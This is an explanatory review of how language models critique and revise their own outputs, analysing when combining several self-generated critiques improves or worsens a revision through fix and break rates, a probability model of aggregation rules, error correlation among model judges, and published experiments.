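# When combining many self-generated critiques improves a revision and when it makes it worse

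## How a language model criticises and revises its own output

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of it, which lets it answer questions, write essays and produce code. Its first attempt often contains mistakes. In self-correction, the same model looks for those mistakes and then rewrites the attempt. This takes more calls to the model but no new training. Developers now build self-correction into many agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

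A critique is text that points out mistakes in an output. A model that critiques the same output several times will often write different critiques, so a developer can combine five or ten of them before the model revises the output. Each critique takes time and costs money. Few researchers have directly tested whether combining critiques produces a better revision than using one critique or none. Much of the evidence comes from related setups, such as specially trained critics, panels of different models and human reviewers.

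### Draft, critique and revision

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) represents the self-refinement loop as three functions. Given a task x, a generator produces a draft, y₀ = G(x). A critic reads the task and the draft and writes a critique, f = C(x, y₀). A reviser reads the task, draft and critique and writes the final version, R(x, y₀, f). Three different models can fill these roles. The critique is self-generated when one model fills all three and the critic has no tools, tests or reference answers to consult.

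Suppose the task is to write two sentences about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, and the model drafts this:

Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. No one else has won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences.

The first sentence contains an error, because the chemistry prize dates from 1911. The second sentence is true. The draft now goes back to the model with an instruction to act as critic. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses an instruction that tells the critic not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can name a specific factual mistake or fallacy, and not to write a new answer. If the critic finds no errors, it replies "No errors found."

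Suppose the critique makes two points: the chemistry prize came in 1911, and the second sentence is false because Linus Pauling also won two Nobel Prizes. The first point is right. The second is plausible but wrong, because one of Pauling's prizes was the Peace Prize. A reviser that acts on both points corrects the date and then writes that Curie and Pauling each won in two sciences. The revision still has one false sentence, as the draft did. Changing something that was already right, as the reviser did with the second sentence, is called overcorrection.

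### Self-Refine

The best-known early version of the loop is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used one model with separate prompts for drafting, criticising and revising. The critique prompt contained examples of feedback that was specific, pointing to a phrase or line, and actionable, proposing a change. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the critique identifies the loop as slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revision uses the formula. The model repeated the criticism and revision for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and critiques kept in the prompt.

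Madaan and colleagues reported that revision improved on a single draft by 5 to 40 percentage points with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gains differed greatly by task. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time, while its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, which left little to revise. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. On a task that required a sentence containing many given words, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round and by only 3 points in the third.

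In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that some of these first drafts were weaker than they had to be. For several tasks, the drafting prompt contained poor instructions or even wrong examples while the revising prompt contained good ones, so part of the gain may only have made up for a bad first draft. This flaw seems to me too minor to explain a 49-point gap in dialogue by itself, but it does make the headline range a poor guide to how much a critique adds.

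### Self-generated critiques and external feedback

A self-generated critique draws only on information the model could have used while drafting. External feedback adds information from outside the model, such as a test run, a search result or a person's comment. In the Curie example, a search for the list of laureates would settle both the date and the objection about Pauling. When Madaan and colleagues used an external source to indicate whether a mathematics answer was wrong, the gain from revising rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points.

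Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the weakness of self-generated critiques to the model having the same blind spots when it criticises as when it writes. If the model has learned the wrong year for the chemistry prize, it will probably approve that year when it checks. External feedback has a different weakness, because the model can misinterpret it. A failed test shows that a program is faulty, but the model may still blame the wrong line. Models have failed to correct themselves without outside help in many experiments, which need separate treatment.

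### Five ways to combine critiques

Suppose the model criticises the Curie draft three times. One critique corrects the date, one raises the mistaken objection about Pauling, and one finds no errors. Each point appears in only one of the three critiques, so counting can't show which is correct. The aggregation rule, which is the method for turning several critiques into one revision, determines what happens to the two points.

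The simplest method is to paste all the critiques into the reviser's prompt. *N-Critics* (2023) describes a system in which the drafting model and several others each comment on the draft, and the drafting model then revises it using the compiled comments. The reviser sees every point, including those that only one critique raises. If it is told to act on all of them, which is the union rule, it makes both good and bad changes, such as correcting a wrong date but spoiling a sentence that was fine. If it can choose which points to act on, the result depends on whether it can tell a good objection from a bad one.

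A further call to the model can instead merge the critiques into one summary. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for reviews of machine-written research papers. Six reviewer roles, all played by one model, wrote up to three comments each. The system dropped any comment that at least three of the other five roles opposed, put the rest to a weighted vote, and had a "chair" merge the remaining comments into three to six recommendations. (These were not self-generated critiques, because the roles could search the literature and a different model had written the papers.) A point raised by only one role survives this process only if the other roles accept it and the chair keeps it. Merging may also weaken the point. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), models that merge reviews with fundamental disagreements often produce "diluted compromises".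 In the Curie example, the summary might only suggest double-checking the dates and leave out the correct year, 1911.

Applying the critiques one after another gives even a point raised in only one critique its own revision. One revision corrects the date, the next makes the draft worse by acting on the Pauling objection, and a later one may or may not undo that. The result also depends on the order, and a critique of the first draft may concern a sentence that an earlier revision removed. Self-Refine avoids that problem by writing each new critique about the latest version. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a system that corrects Chinese grammar, and stops when the critic accepts the sentence or the rounds run out.

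The same grammar system offers a fourth method, in which the reviser makes a separate revision from each critique. The program then compares the revisions character by character and keeps only changes that appear in more than half of them. This removes lone points by design, so the Curie draft would stay unchanged, with its second sentence safe but its date still wrong. Chang and colleagues used a specially trained critic rather than self-generated critiques, and their results belong with the other experiments on the number of critiques. When the output is a single number or word, a program can vote on whole answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), for example, takes the most common of several revised answers.

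The last method also makes several revisions, but it selects the best one and keeps all of it. A point that only one critique raises is therefore kept or dropped along with everything else in its revision. For Curie this could give the ideal result, because the revision that follows the first critique has the right date and an intact second sentence. But something has to identify that revision as the best, and if the model that wrote 1921 does the selecting, it may well choose the original.

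### Fix rate and break rate

Counting only the final score hides what a revision did. The fix rate is the share of faulty answers that the revision puts right, and the break rate is the share of sound answers that it spoils. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that the two rates account exactly for any change in the score. If p is the share of answers that were right at the start, then

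change in score = (1 − p) × fix rate − p × break rate.

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the fewer of them a revision can spoil before it lowers the score. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right at the start. A revision that corrects 6 of the 10 wrong answers (a fix rate of 60%) and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones (a break rate of 10%) lowers the score from 90 to 87. With the same rates but only 50 right answers at the start, it would correct 30, spoil 5 and raise the score to 75. To break even, the fix rate must be p/(1 − p) times the break rate, where p is the share of answers that were right before the revision. That multiple is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%.

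Self-revision can lower a model's accuracy. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 models reconsider their own answers without outside information. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, repaired 122 wrong answers (a fix rate of 35.0%) and spoiled 159 right ones (a break rate of 5.4%). Its accuracy fell by 1.1 points despite the higher fix rate, because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

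A draft can get worse because the critique is wrong or because the reviser applies it badly. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a very small reviser had made a large model's draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser had altered sound passages while trying to apply it. These cases come from the most unequal pairing in the experiment, a critic with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a reviser with 0.6 billion. When the two roles are more evenly matched, the critique can be the main cause of failure. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures of Self-Refine and attributed 33% to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, and 6% to the reviser.

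Evidence from outside the text can sharply reduce how often a model introduces errors into correct text. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models that corrected speech transcripts without access to the recording spoiled between 12.8% and 31.9% of the error-free transcripts. In one case, "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". With the audio, the models spoiled at most 2.6%, but they also repaired slightly fewer errors because they made fewer changes.

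### Two controls for a fair test

A revision may be better only because the model has had another try, so the first control is a second pass in which the model rewrites its draft without feedback. Yang and colleagues ran this control on five tasks and found that even their smallest critic improved on it, by between about 4.6 and 11.1 points on the four tasks with percentage scores. In the equivalent test of Self-Refine, 27.5% of programs ran faster after specific feedback, 26.0% after generic feedback and 24.8% after none, so most of the gain on that task did not depend on the critique's content.

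The control also detects a more trivial effect, in which a second pass only corrects the format of an answer. This can change the score because scoring programs often fail to read answers in the wrong format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the two effects in small and mid-sized models, and attributes almost all of the change in their scores to format.

The second control is to compare methods at equal compute, measured by either the number of model calls or the amount of generated text. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, as Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. Those calls could instead generate seven independent answers, with the final answer chosen by vote. In his tests of small models on mathematics, no method reliably beat this kind of repeated sampling at equal compute. *CoRefine* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that uses the model's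 confidence to decide when to stop revising.

Combining critiques makes this control more important because it takes more model calls. A single critique and revision takes three calls, including the draft. With five critiques of one draft, pasting them all into one revision prompt takes seven calls, and merging them first takes eight. Writing a revision for each critique takes eleven, whether the revisions are made in sequence or voted on, and having a model pick the best one adds a twelfth. Both controls date back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders and colleagues found that good critiques helped large models revise, but that with similar compute it might be better to generate several revisions without critiques and keep the best.

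### Why more feedback should help

There are good reasons to expect more feedback to give a better revision. Any critique may help because, as Saunders and colleagues put it, "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", and one reading catches things that another misses. When Saunders and colleagues showed people eight model-written critiques of a summary with a deliberately planted flaw, the share who found the flaw rose from 27% to 45%, and the proportion of valid criticisms hardly fell. These people could ignore a bad critique. A model can sometimes do so too, since the feedback was partly wrong in a third of Self-Refine's successes.

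In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied papers that two separate committees had reviewed for a machine-learning conference. They estimate that one human reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that reviewers would eventually raise if the group kept growing. More reviewers should therefore find more real faults, but with diminishing returns, since *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) notes that the share of problems solved at least once rises steeply with repeated attempts and then flattens.

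Combining more critiques also adds false points. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of model review raised the number of findings by 63% but the number of true errors found by only 15%. Among the human reviews, Liu and colleagues found that the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18.2% of the concrete criticisms, and that 81% of issues were each raised by only one reviewer. A majority rule would have discarded all of those single-reviewer issues, including the valid ones, while the union rule would have passed every refuted criticism to the person revising the paper. Critiques from one model probably overlap more than reviews by different people, in both their mistakes and their correct findings.

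## What probability theory predicts about adding critiques

Whether extra critiques help depends on how fast true and false points accumulate, which can be calculated exactly in a small probability model. Suppose each critique, independently of the others, reports any given real flaw with probability p and attacks any given sound passage with probability q. The reviser acts on every point that the aggregation rule lets through. Acting on a true point repairs a flaw and scores +1, acting on a false point spoils a sound passage and scores −1, and leaving the draft alone scores 0.

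Suppose a draft has 4 real flaws and 20 sound passages, and a critic has p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. On average, the critic flags 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 flaws and 20 × 0.2 = 4 sound passages per critique, for a score of −1.6. The score is negative because the draft has five times as many sound passages as flaws, while the critic is only three times as likely to flag a flaw as a sound passage.

### The union rule

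Under the union rule, a flaw goes unrepaired only if all N critiques miss it, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The reviser therefore repairs a given flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and spoils a given sound passage with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. With five critiques of the example draft, the reviser repairs 99% of the flaws and spoils 67% of the sound passages, for a score of about −9.5. As N grows, the score falls towards −16, which is the score for repairing every flaw and spoiling every sound passage.

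If the draft has F flaws and S sound passages, critique N + 1 adds F × p(1 − p)ᴺ repairs and S × q(1 − q)ᴺ spoiled passages. When p is larger than q, the added repairs shrink faster than the added damage. So if the first critique does more harm than good, every later one does too, and even if the first does more good than harm, later ones eventually do the reverse. For example, with a cautious critic (p = 0.3 and q = 0.02), the score rises from +0.8 with one critique to +1.5 with four, falls from the fifth onwards, and is below zero by the eleventh.

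### The majority rule

Under the majority rule, a point survives only if more than half of the critiques make it. For a real flaw, the probability of that is the upper tail of the binomial distribution, which is the sum, over every k greater than N/2, of

C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k critiques out of N. For a sound passage, q takes the place of p. With five critiques in the original example, the chance of repairing a flaw rises from 60% to 68%, and the chance of spoiling a sound passage falls from 20% to 6%. The score is about +1.6, the first positive result for this critic.

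Voting pushes probabilities above one half towards one and those below one half towards zero. This removes false points effectively, but it also removes true ones when the critic is weak. If a single critique has probability p = 0.3 of finding a given flaw, a majority of five critiques finds it only 16% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10%.

The table gives the average score for three critics on the same draft.

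| Critic | One critique | Five, union rule | Five, at least two agree | Five, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, q = 0.2 | −1.6 | −9.5 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.2 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −3.4 | −0.5 |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.02 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

For the critic in the middle row, majority voting makes the revision less harmful, but the draft would still be better left alone. For the cautious critic in the bottom row, majority voting does slightly worse than a single critique because there were few false points to remove. Both other ways of using five critiques do better.

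The model also gives the best threshold. A point that k of the N critiques make is worth acting on if

F × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ > S × qᵏ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Each critique that makes a point multiplies the odds that the point is true by p/q, and each critique that omits it multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). With five critiques, at least three must make the point for the first critic in the table, two for the cautious critic, and all five for the critic in the middle row. Majority rule is therefore only one of several possible thresholds. Chang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in grammar correction, where raising the threshold increased the share of edits that were correct but reduced the share of errors caught.

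### Real critics and revisers

If a true point helps a revision as much as a false one harms it, a single critique helps on average only if more than half of its points are true. Measurements fall on both sides of that threshold. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked by hand every claim that a model had flagged as contradicting a medical guideline. Only 45% to 51% were genuine errors. Neither figure is q, the chance that a critique attacks a particular sound passage.

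The model also uses the same p for every flaw, but real critics find some kinds of flaws far more often than others. On the astrophysics papers in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 79.5% of the planted numerical errors but only 18.2% of the citation errors. If all errors of one type were equally hard to find, a majority vote of five independent critiques would catch 94% of the numerical errors but only 4.5% of the citation errors. The union rule would catch 63% of the citation errors. So a majority vote can improve a critic on the types of error it already finds well while making it almost useless on those it finds poorly, and a score averaged over all errors could hide the loss.

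Adding critiques does not help with flaws whose p is zero or close to it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. He did not measure false positives, so the 93 shows only the benefit of the union rule.

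The table depends most on the assumption that the reviser carries out every surviving point. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, a smaller model checked each claim against retrieved guideline text, and GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that had failed the check. Of 59 genuine errors, 38 were fully corrected. Of 75 claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, 15 became errors in the rewriting and 17 became weaker, while the rest mostly survived or had mixed results.

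Suppose the reviser in the original example repairs 64% of the flaws that critiques point out and spoils 20% of the sound passages they criticise, in line with those counts. One critique then scores +0.7, five under the union rule score −0.1, and five under the majority rule score +1.5. The order is the same as before, but the union rule now does little net harm. If the reviser spoiled only 5% of the criticised sound passages, the union rule would do better than the majority rule, at +1.9 against +1.7. A reviser that can recognise bad objections can therefore filter them out without voting, which would also discard valid points that only one critique makes. However, the cardiology reviser had guideline text to support each objection, and a model that reads its own unsupported critiques may be easier to mislead.

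### Critiques that share mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the model, because critiques from one model come from the same training and read the same draft. The error correlation r measures how far two critics tend to be wrong in the same places. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The average of N independent judgments has 1/N times the variance of a single judgment. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is instead (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single judgment. Setting this equal to the variance of n independent judgments and solving for n gives the effective number of critiques:

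effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

As N grows, the number of independent critics that N critics count as approaches a ceiling of 1/r. With r = 0.39, five critics count as about 2.0 independent ones, nine count as about 2.2, and the ceiling is about 2.6.

The formula describes how much averaging steadies a result, and it doesn't directly give the score of a revision. A simple version of shared error does. Suppose that on a fraction r of the passages all critiques repeat a single reading, and on the rest they are independent. The correlation between any two critiques is then exactly r, and the expected score is

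r × (score of one critique) + (1 − r) × (score of N independent critiques).

With r = 0.39, five critiques in the original example score +0.3 instead of +1.6 under the majority rule, and −6.4 instead of −9.5 under the union rule. Critiques that repeat each other add less help and less damage. Under the majority rule, the score would approach +4 as the number of independent critiques grew, with every flaw repaired and nothing spoiled, but with this much overlap the limit is +1.8.

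### Measurements on panels of model judges

The best estimates of r come from panels of judges, which are models that grade or classify text. The hope behind such panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which uses the same arithmetic as the majority rule. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

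*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached an accuracy of about 94% by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

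The effective number stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across three datasets of sentence pairs, a task of choosing the better of two answers, and several changes of prompt. The first five judges supplied 90% of what all nine did. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Picking models from different companies didn't help much either, because each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different companies. Items that are hard for every judge explain little of this. When Kohli controlled for how much the human annotators disagreed about each item, that accounted for only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

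A much larger panel gave about the same result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models on the same three collections and found 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when they scored each judgment as right or wrong. When they measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, the same votes were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators. The effective number therefore depends on how error is measured, and a count for right-or-wrong verdicts may not carry over to another task.

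*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a more varied panel, in which five small open models each used two kinds of prompt to choose between two answers. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges counted as 3.5 independent judges. Stronger models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies, each with an accuracy above 90%, had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as 1.4. But a panel's accuracy also depends on how good its judges are. The three models' majority vote was 93% accurate, compared with 92% for a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges that had an effective number of 3.8.

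Hossain and colleagues also found a case in which the effective number is misleading. They altered the reference labels so that judges biased towards one answer position would be wrong together. As they raised the share of altered labels to 20%, the majority decisions became less reliable, but the overall correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. This correlation is an average over all pairs of judges, so it can miss a mistake that only a few of them share.

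These panels show that using more models, or different ones, doesn't guarantee independent errors. We can't take the value of r for critiques from them, because it could be lower or higher. A judge picks from two or three fixed answers, so two judges who are both wrong often have to give the same wrong answer. Critiques are free text, and two bad ones can attack entirely different passages, so false points might overlap less than false verdicts do. On the other hand, most of the panels consist of different models, whereas self-generated critiques all come from one. When Hossain and colleagues trained one base model twice, changing only the random seed, the two versions' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Two critiques from exactly the same model probably overlap at least as much.

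### Overlap between repeated critiques from one model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. It then reviewed each piece in a new session, without the conversation that had produced it. One review found 27% of the errors on average. Two independent reviews at that rate would find 47%, but the actual pairs found between 30% and 43%. Any two of these reviews shared about 52% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% when one came from a different model.

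This evidence is limited because Song used a program to match findings to errors, nobody checked its matches by hand, and the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output. The errors were also planted, so the overlap could be greater on a model's natural mistakes, where the same blind spots affect every review.

Larger numbers of reviews lead to a similar estimate. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of code review on real software projects, a single review by Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13.9% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. When the same model wrote ten reviews and merged them, the merged review found 30.4%. Ten independent reviews would have found about 78% between them, so the merged review found only as much as 2.4 independent reviews would. The merging step may have dropped some true points, so the reviews may have overlapped less than this suggests. Even so, merging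 ten reviews more than doubled the share of problems found.

The cardiology study seems to contradict this, but its results reflect variety among drafts as much as variety among critiques of one draft. Single runs caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%, almost exactly what independence predicts. However, each run began with a newly written answer, so an error in one run might not have existed in the next.

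These figures all concern true points, but whether a majority vote helps depends just as much on whether false points recur, and the evidence on that conflicts. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), five configurations of Claude models scanned ten small programs for security flaws, five times each with identical instructions. Of the findings that matched a list of known flaws, 85% appeared in all five scans. Of the other findings, half appeared in only one scan and 14% in all five. A majority vote would have helped here, keeping nearly all of the first group and dropping about two thirds of the second.

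The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. A finding counted as a match if it named the right type of flaw anywhere in the program, whereas two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they pointed to the same line. Snyk, which ran the test, took the list of known flaws from its own scanning tool, so some of the unmatched findings were probably real flaws. In all 25 scans of one program, the models also reported a database attack at a place where the code only printed a message, so no voting threshold would have removed that false alarm.

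A larger study, of literature screening, also suggests that repeated runs share false positives. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 records twice under the same instructions, keeping those that seemed relevant. Both runs missed the same 40 of the 316 relevant records, whereas independent runs would have shared about 9 misses. The published counts imply an error correlation of 0.68 on the relevant records and 0.81 on the irrelevant ones, so the model repeated its false positives more consistently than its misses. Free-text critiques may well vary more than yes-or-no screening decisions. But if critiques overlapped as much, five of them under the majority rule would score about −1.0 in the original example, which is slightly better than the −1.6 of a single critique but worse than no revision.

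## Experiments with a single critique

Under the union rule, extra critiques can help only if the first one does, so we first need to know whether a single self-generated critique improves a revision. Most early experiments found that it did not, while several newer ones report gains. Nearly all of these experiments give the reviser one critique at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about combining critiques. They do measure the abilities to find and correct errors in a draft, which any combination relies on.

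### Early failures on reasoning tasks

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had four models answer questions, criticise their own answers and answer again, for up to two rounds and without outside information. No model became more accurate on any of the test sets. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on the same problems, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

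On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It turned right answers wrong more often than it turned wrong answers right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge their own reasoning. They suggest that the model did so badly on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking it to find problems pushed it towards another option. The wording of the request also mattered. After one round, GPT-4-Turbo had lost 3.5 points on mathematics with one prompt but only 0.5 points, or one question out of 200, with another.

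Some earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A program checked each answer and the model revised only the wrong ones, which holds the break rate at zero. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, and the model repaired 57% of its wrong answers in at most two attempts. But each question has five options, so guessing randomly among the remaining options would have repaired 50%. Most of the apparent self-correction could therefore have come from knowing which answers to discard.

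Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of tasks. They found no reliable evidence that prompting a model for feedback on its own work generally improves its best first answer, and they identified generating the feedback as the weak step. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback or had been trained on large amounts of data. It also worked on tasks whose answers, such as lists of names, have parts that a model can check separately.

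### Newer results that report gains

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares self-correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy from a plain first answer, in percentage points, averaged over several models. RCI asks the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. CoVe has the model check its answer with separate verification questions. Reflexion has the model write reflections on its earlier attempts, and its designers meant it to work with external tools.

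| Method | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | +5.3 | +1.1 | +22.1 |
| CoVe | +5.8 | −1.4 | +18.9 |
| RCI | +0.5 | −3.7 | +1.4 |
| Reflexion without tools | −18.8 | −16.1 | +0.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no revision | +5.5 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues based their mathematics and CommonSenseQA prompts on RCI. In CorrectBench, RCI also gained almost nothing on mathematics and lost accuracy on CommonSenseQA. The gains came from other methods, and on school mathematics they were about as large as the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer, without any critique.

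The gain on GPQA is harder to dismiss, because step-by-step reasoning did not reproduce it. However, the plain first answers scored only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Many of those answers may have failed only because of their format, which a second pass can correct without finding any scientific mistake. The main comparison has no second pass without critique, so it can't separate the effect of correcting the format from the effect of finding scientific mistakes.

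*Refining Over Resampling* compares repeated self-critique with a plain vote over eight solutions. In its method, a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. Over four rounds, it continues or rewrites the reasoning in each solution, criticises it and corrects it. The most common of the eight final answers is then chosen. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with the plain vote.

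The critiques account for only 2.4 points of that 28.6-point gain, since accuracy was still 55.6% when the corrector received the reasoning but no critique. Across two models and five datasets, adding the critique raised accuracy in nine of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in the tenth, but on the three smallest datasets the change never exceeded two problems. The full method also takes 104 model calls per problem, while the plain vote takes eight, so an equal-compute comparison would have given the vote many more solutions.

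The same experiments tracked how often a correction fixed a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. For some models, in some rounds, corrections spoiled more solutions than they fixed. The answers chosen by vote still improved, because a vote can be right even when a few solutions are wrong. In one geometry problem with the answer 28°, five of the eight solutions ended at the right answer and the other three ended at 112°, 62° and 152°. The solution that ended at 112° had been right in the second and third rounds, but the critique missed the error that spoiled it in the fourth.

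Another of those eight solutions had a flawed argument but the right answer. The critique criticized the argument and then proposed an equation that would have made the angle −34°. The corrector did not use the equation. It rebuilt the argument and kept the answer of 28°. So a partly wrong critique does not always produce a worse revision, even with a fairly small model.

Adding more rounds had no consistent effect. On a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight solutions scored 25.0% after two rounds, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. Each extra round adds a rewrite as well as a critique, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding critiques.

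### How much a critique adds to a second pass

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, revising with a critique worked better than a second pass without one. Even a critic of 0.6 billion parameters added several points on every task with a percentage score. When they varied the critic's size up to 32 billion parameters and kept the other roles fixed, scores with the best and worst critics differed by 4 to 9 points. Varying the reviser over the same range of sizes changed scores by 13 to 50 points.

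One example suggests why a small critic is often good enough. In a task to plan meetings with two people, the draft gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75 and scheduled Nancy before she was available. The small critic found only the first mistake, while the large one found both. On logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large critic's were not misleading. The large critic's main advantage was finding more errors, but the final revisions improved only modestly, so some of the extra information probably went unused.

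The reviser could also cancel the benefit of the critique. When the largest models wrote the draft and the critique, the revision still scored below the first draft in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. The smallest reviser made the draft worse on all five tasks. Yang and colleagues examined failures by hand and found that nine of the 50 critiques were misleading. The small reviser followed all nine, while a 32-billion-parameter reviser given the same critiques ignored them and kept the original solution.

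The difference from *Refining Over Resampling* is probably partly due to the tasks. A meeting plan or a logic puzzle has a list of conditions that a critic can check the draft against. To find a mistake in a mathematical solution, the critic may have to solve much of the problem again. The prompts also differed, since Yang and colleagues gave their critics worked examples.

A critique can also make the result worse. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which a model plans how to answer a question from a database, then criticises and revises the plan until no major objection remains, before the system writes any code. On 100 simple questions, switching off the critique raised the success rate from 61% to 68%. In a version that could not repair its code after an error, switching it off raised the rate from 59% to 64%.

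Khurana attributes the loss to overcorrection. The critic raised unlikely cases, such as a filter that returns no rows, and the model rewrote sound plans to guard against them. Some of the difference may be chance, because three runs of the full system with the same model scored 60%, 60% and 64%. Still, we would expect a loss under the break-even rule when most first attempts are right. The model answered 68% of questions correctly without critique, so the critique stage's fix rate must be more than twice its break rate to avoid lowering the score. Khurana recommends keeping critique for complex tasks with several stages, but this experiment did not test it on them.

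### The effects of training and task type

Differences in training may also explain the mixed results. The models that Huang and colleagues tested were not specially trained to correct themselves. *Refining Over Resampling* cites two later methods that provide such training. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train self-correction over several turns. ReVISE trains a model to check its answer and decide whether to stop or revise. In CorrectBench, however, the methods that relied on training generally did worse than the prompted ones, a result that Tie and colleagues attribute to smaller models and narrower training.

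Many recent models are trained to reason at length before they answer, and they often check their work as they do. A separate critique may add less to these models because they have already made the corrections they can. In CorrectBench, DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its original score on most datasets, which fits this explanation because its developers had trained it on the reasoning patterns of such a model. If the explanation is right, a small gain from critique doesn't show that a model is poor at self-correction.

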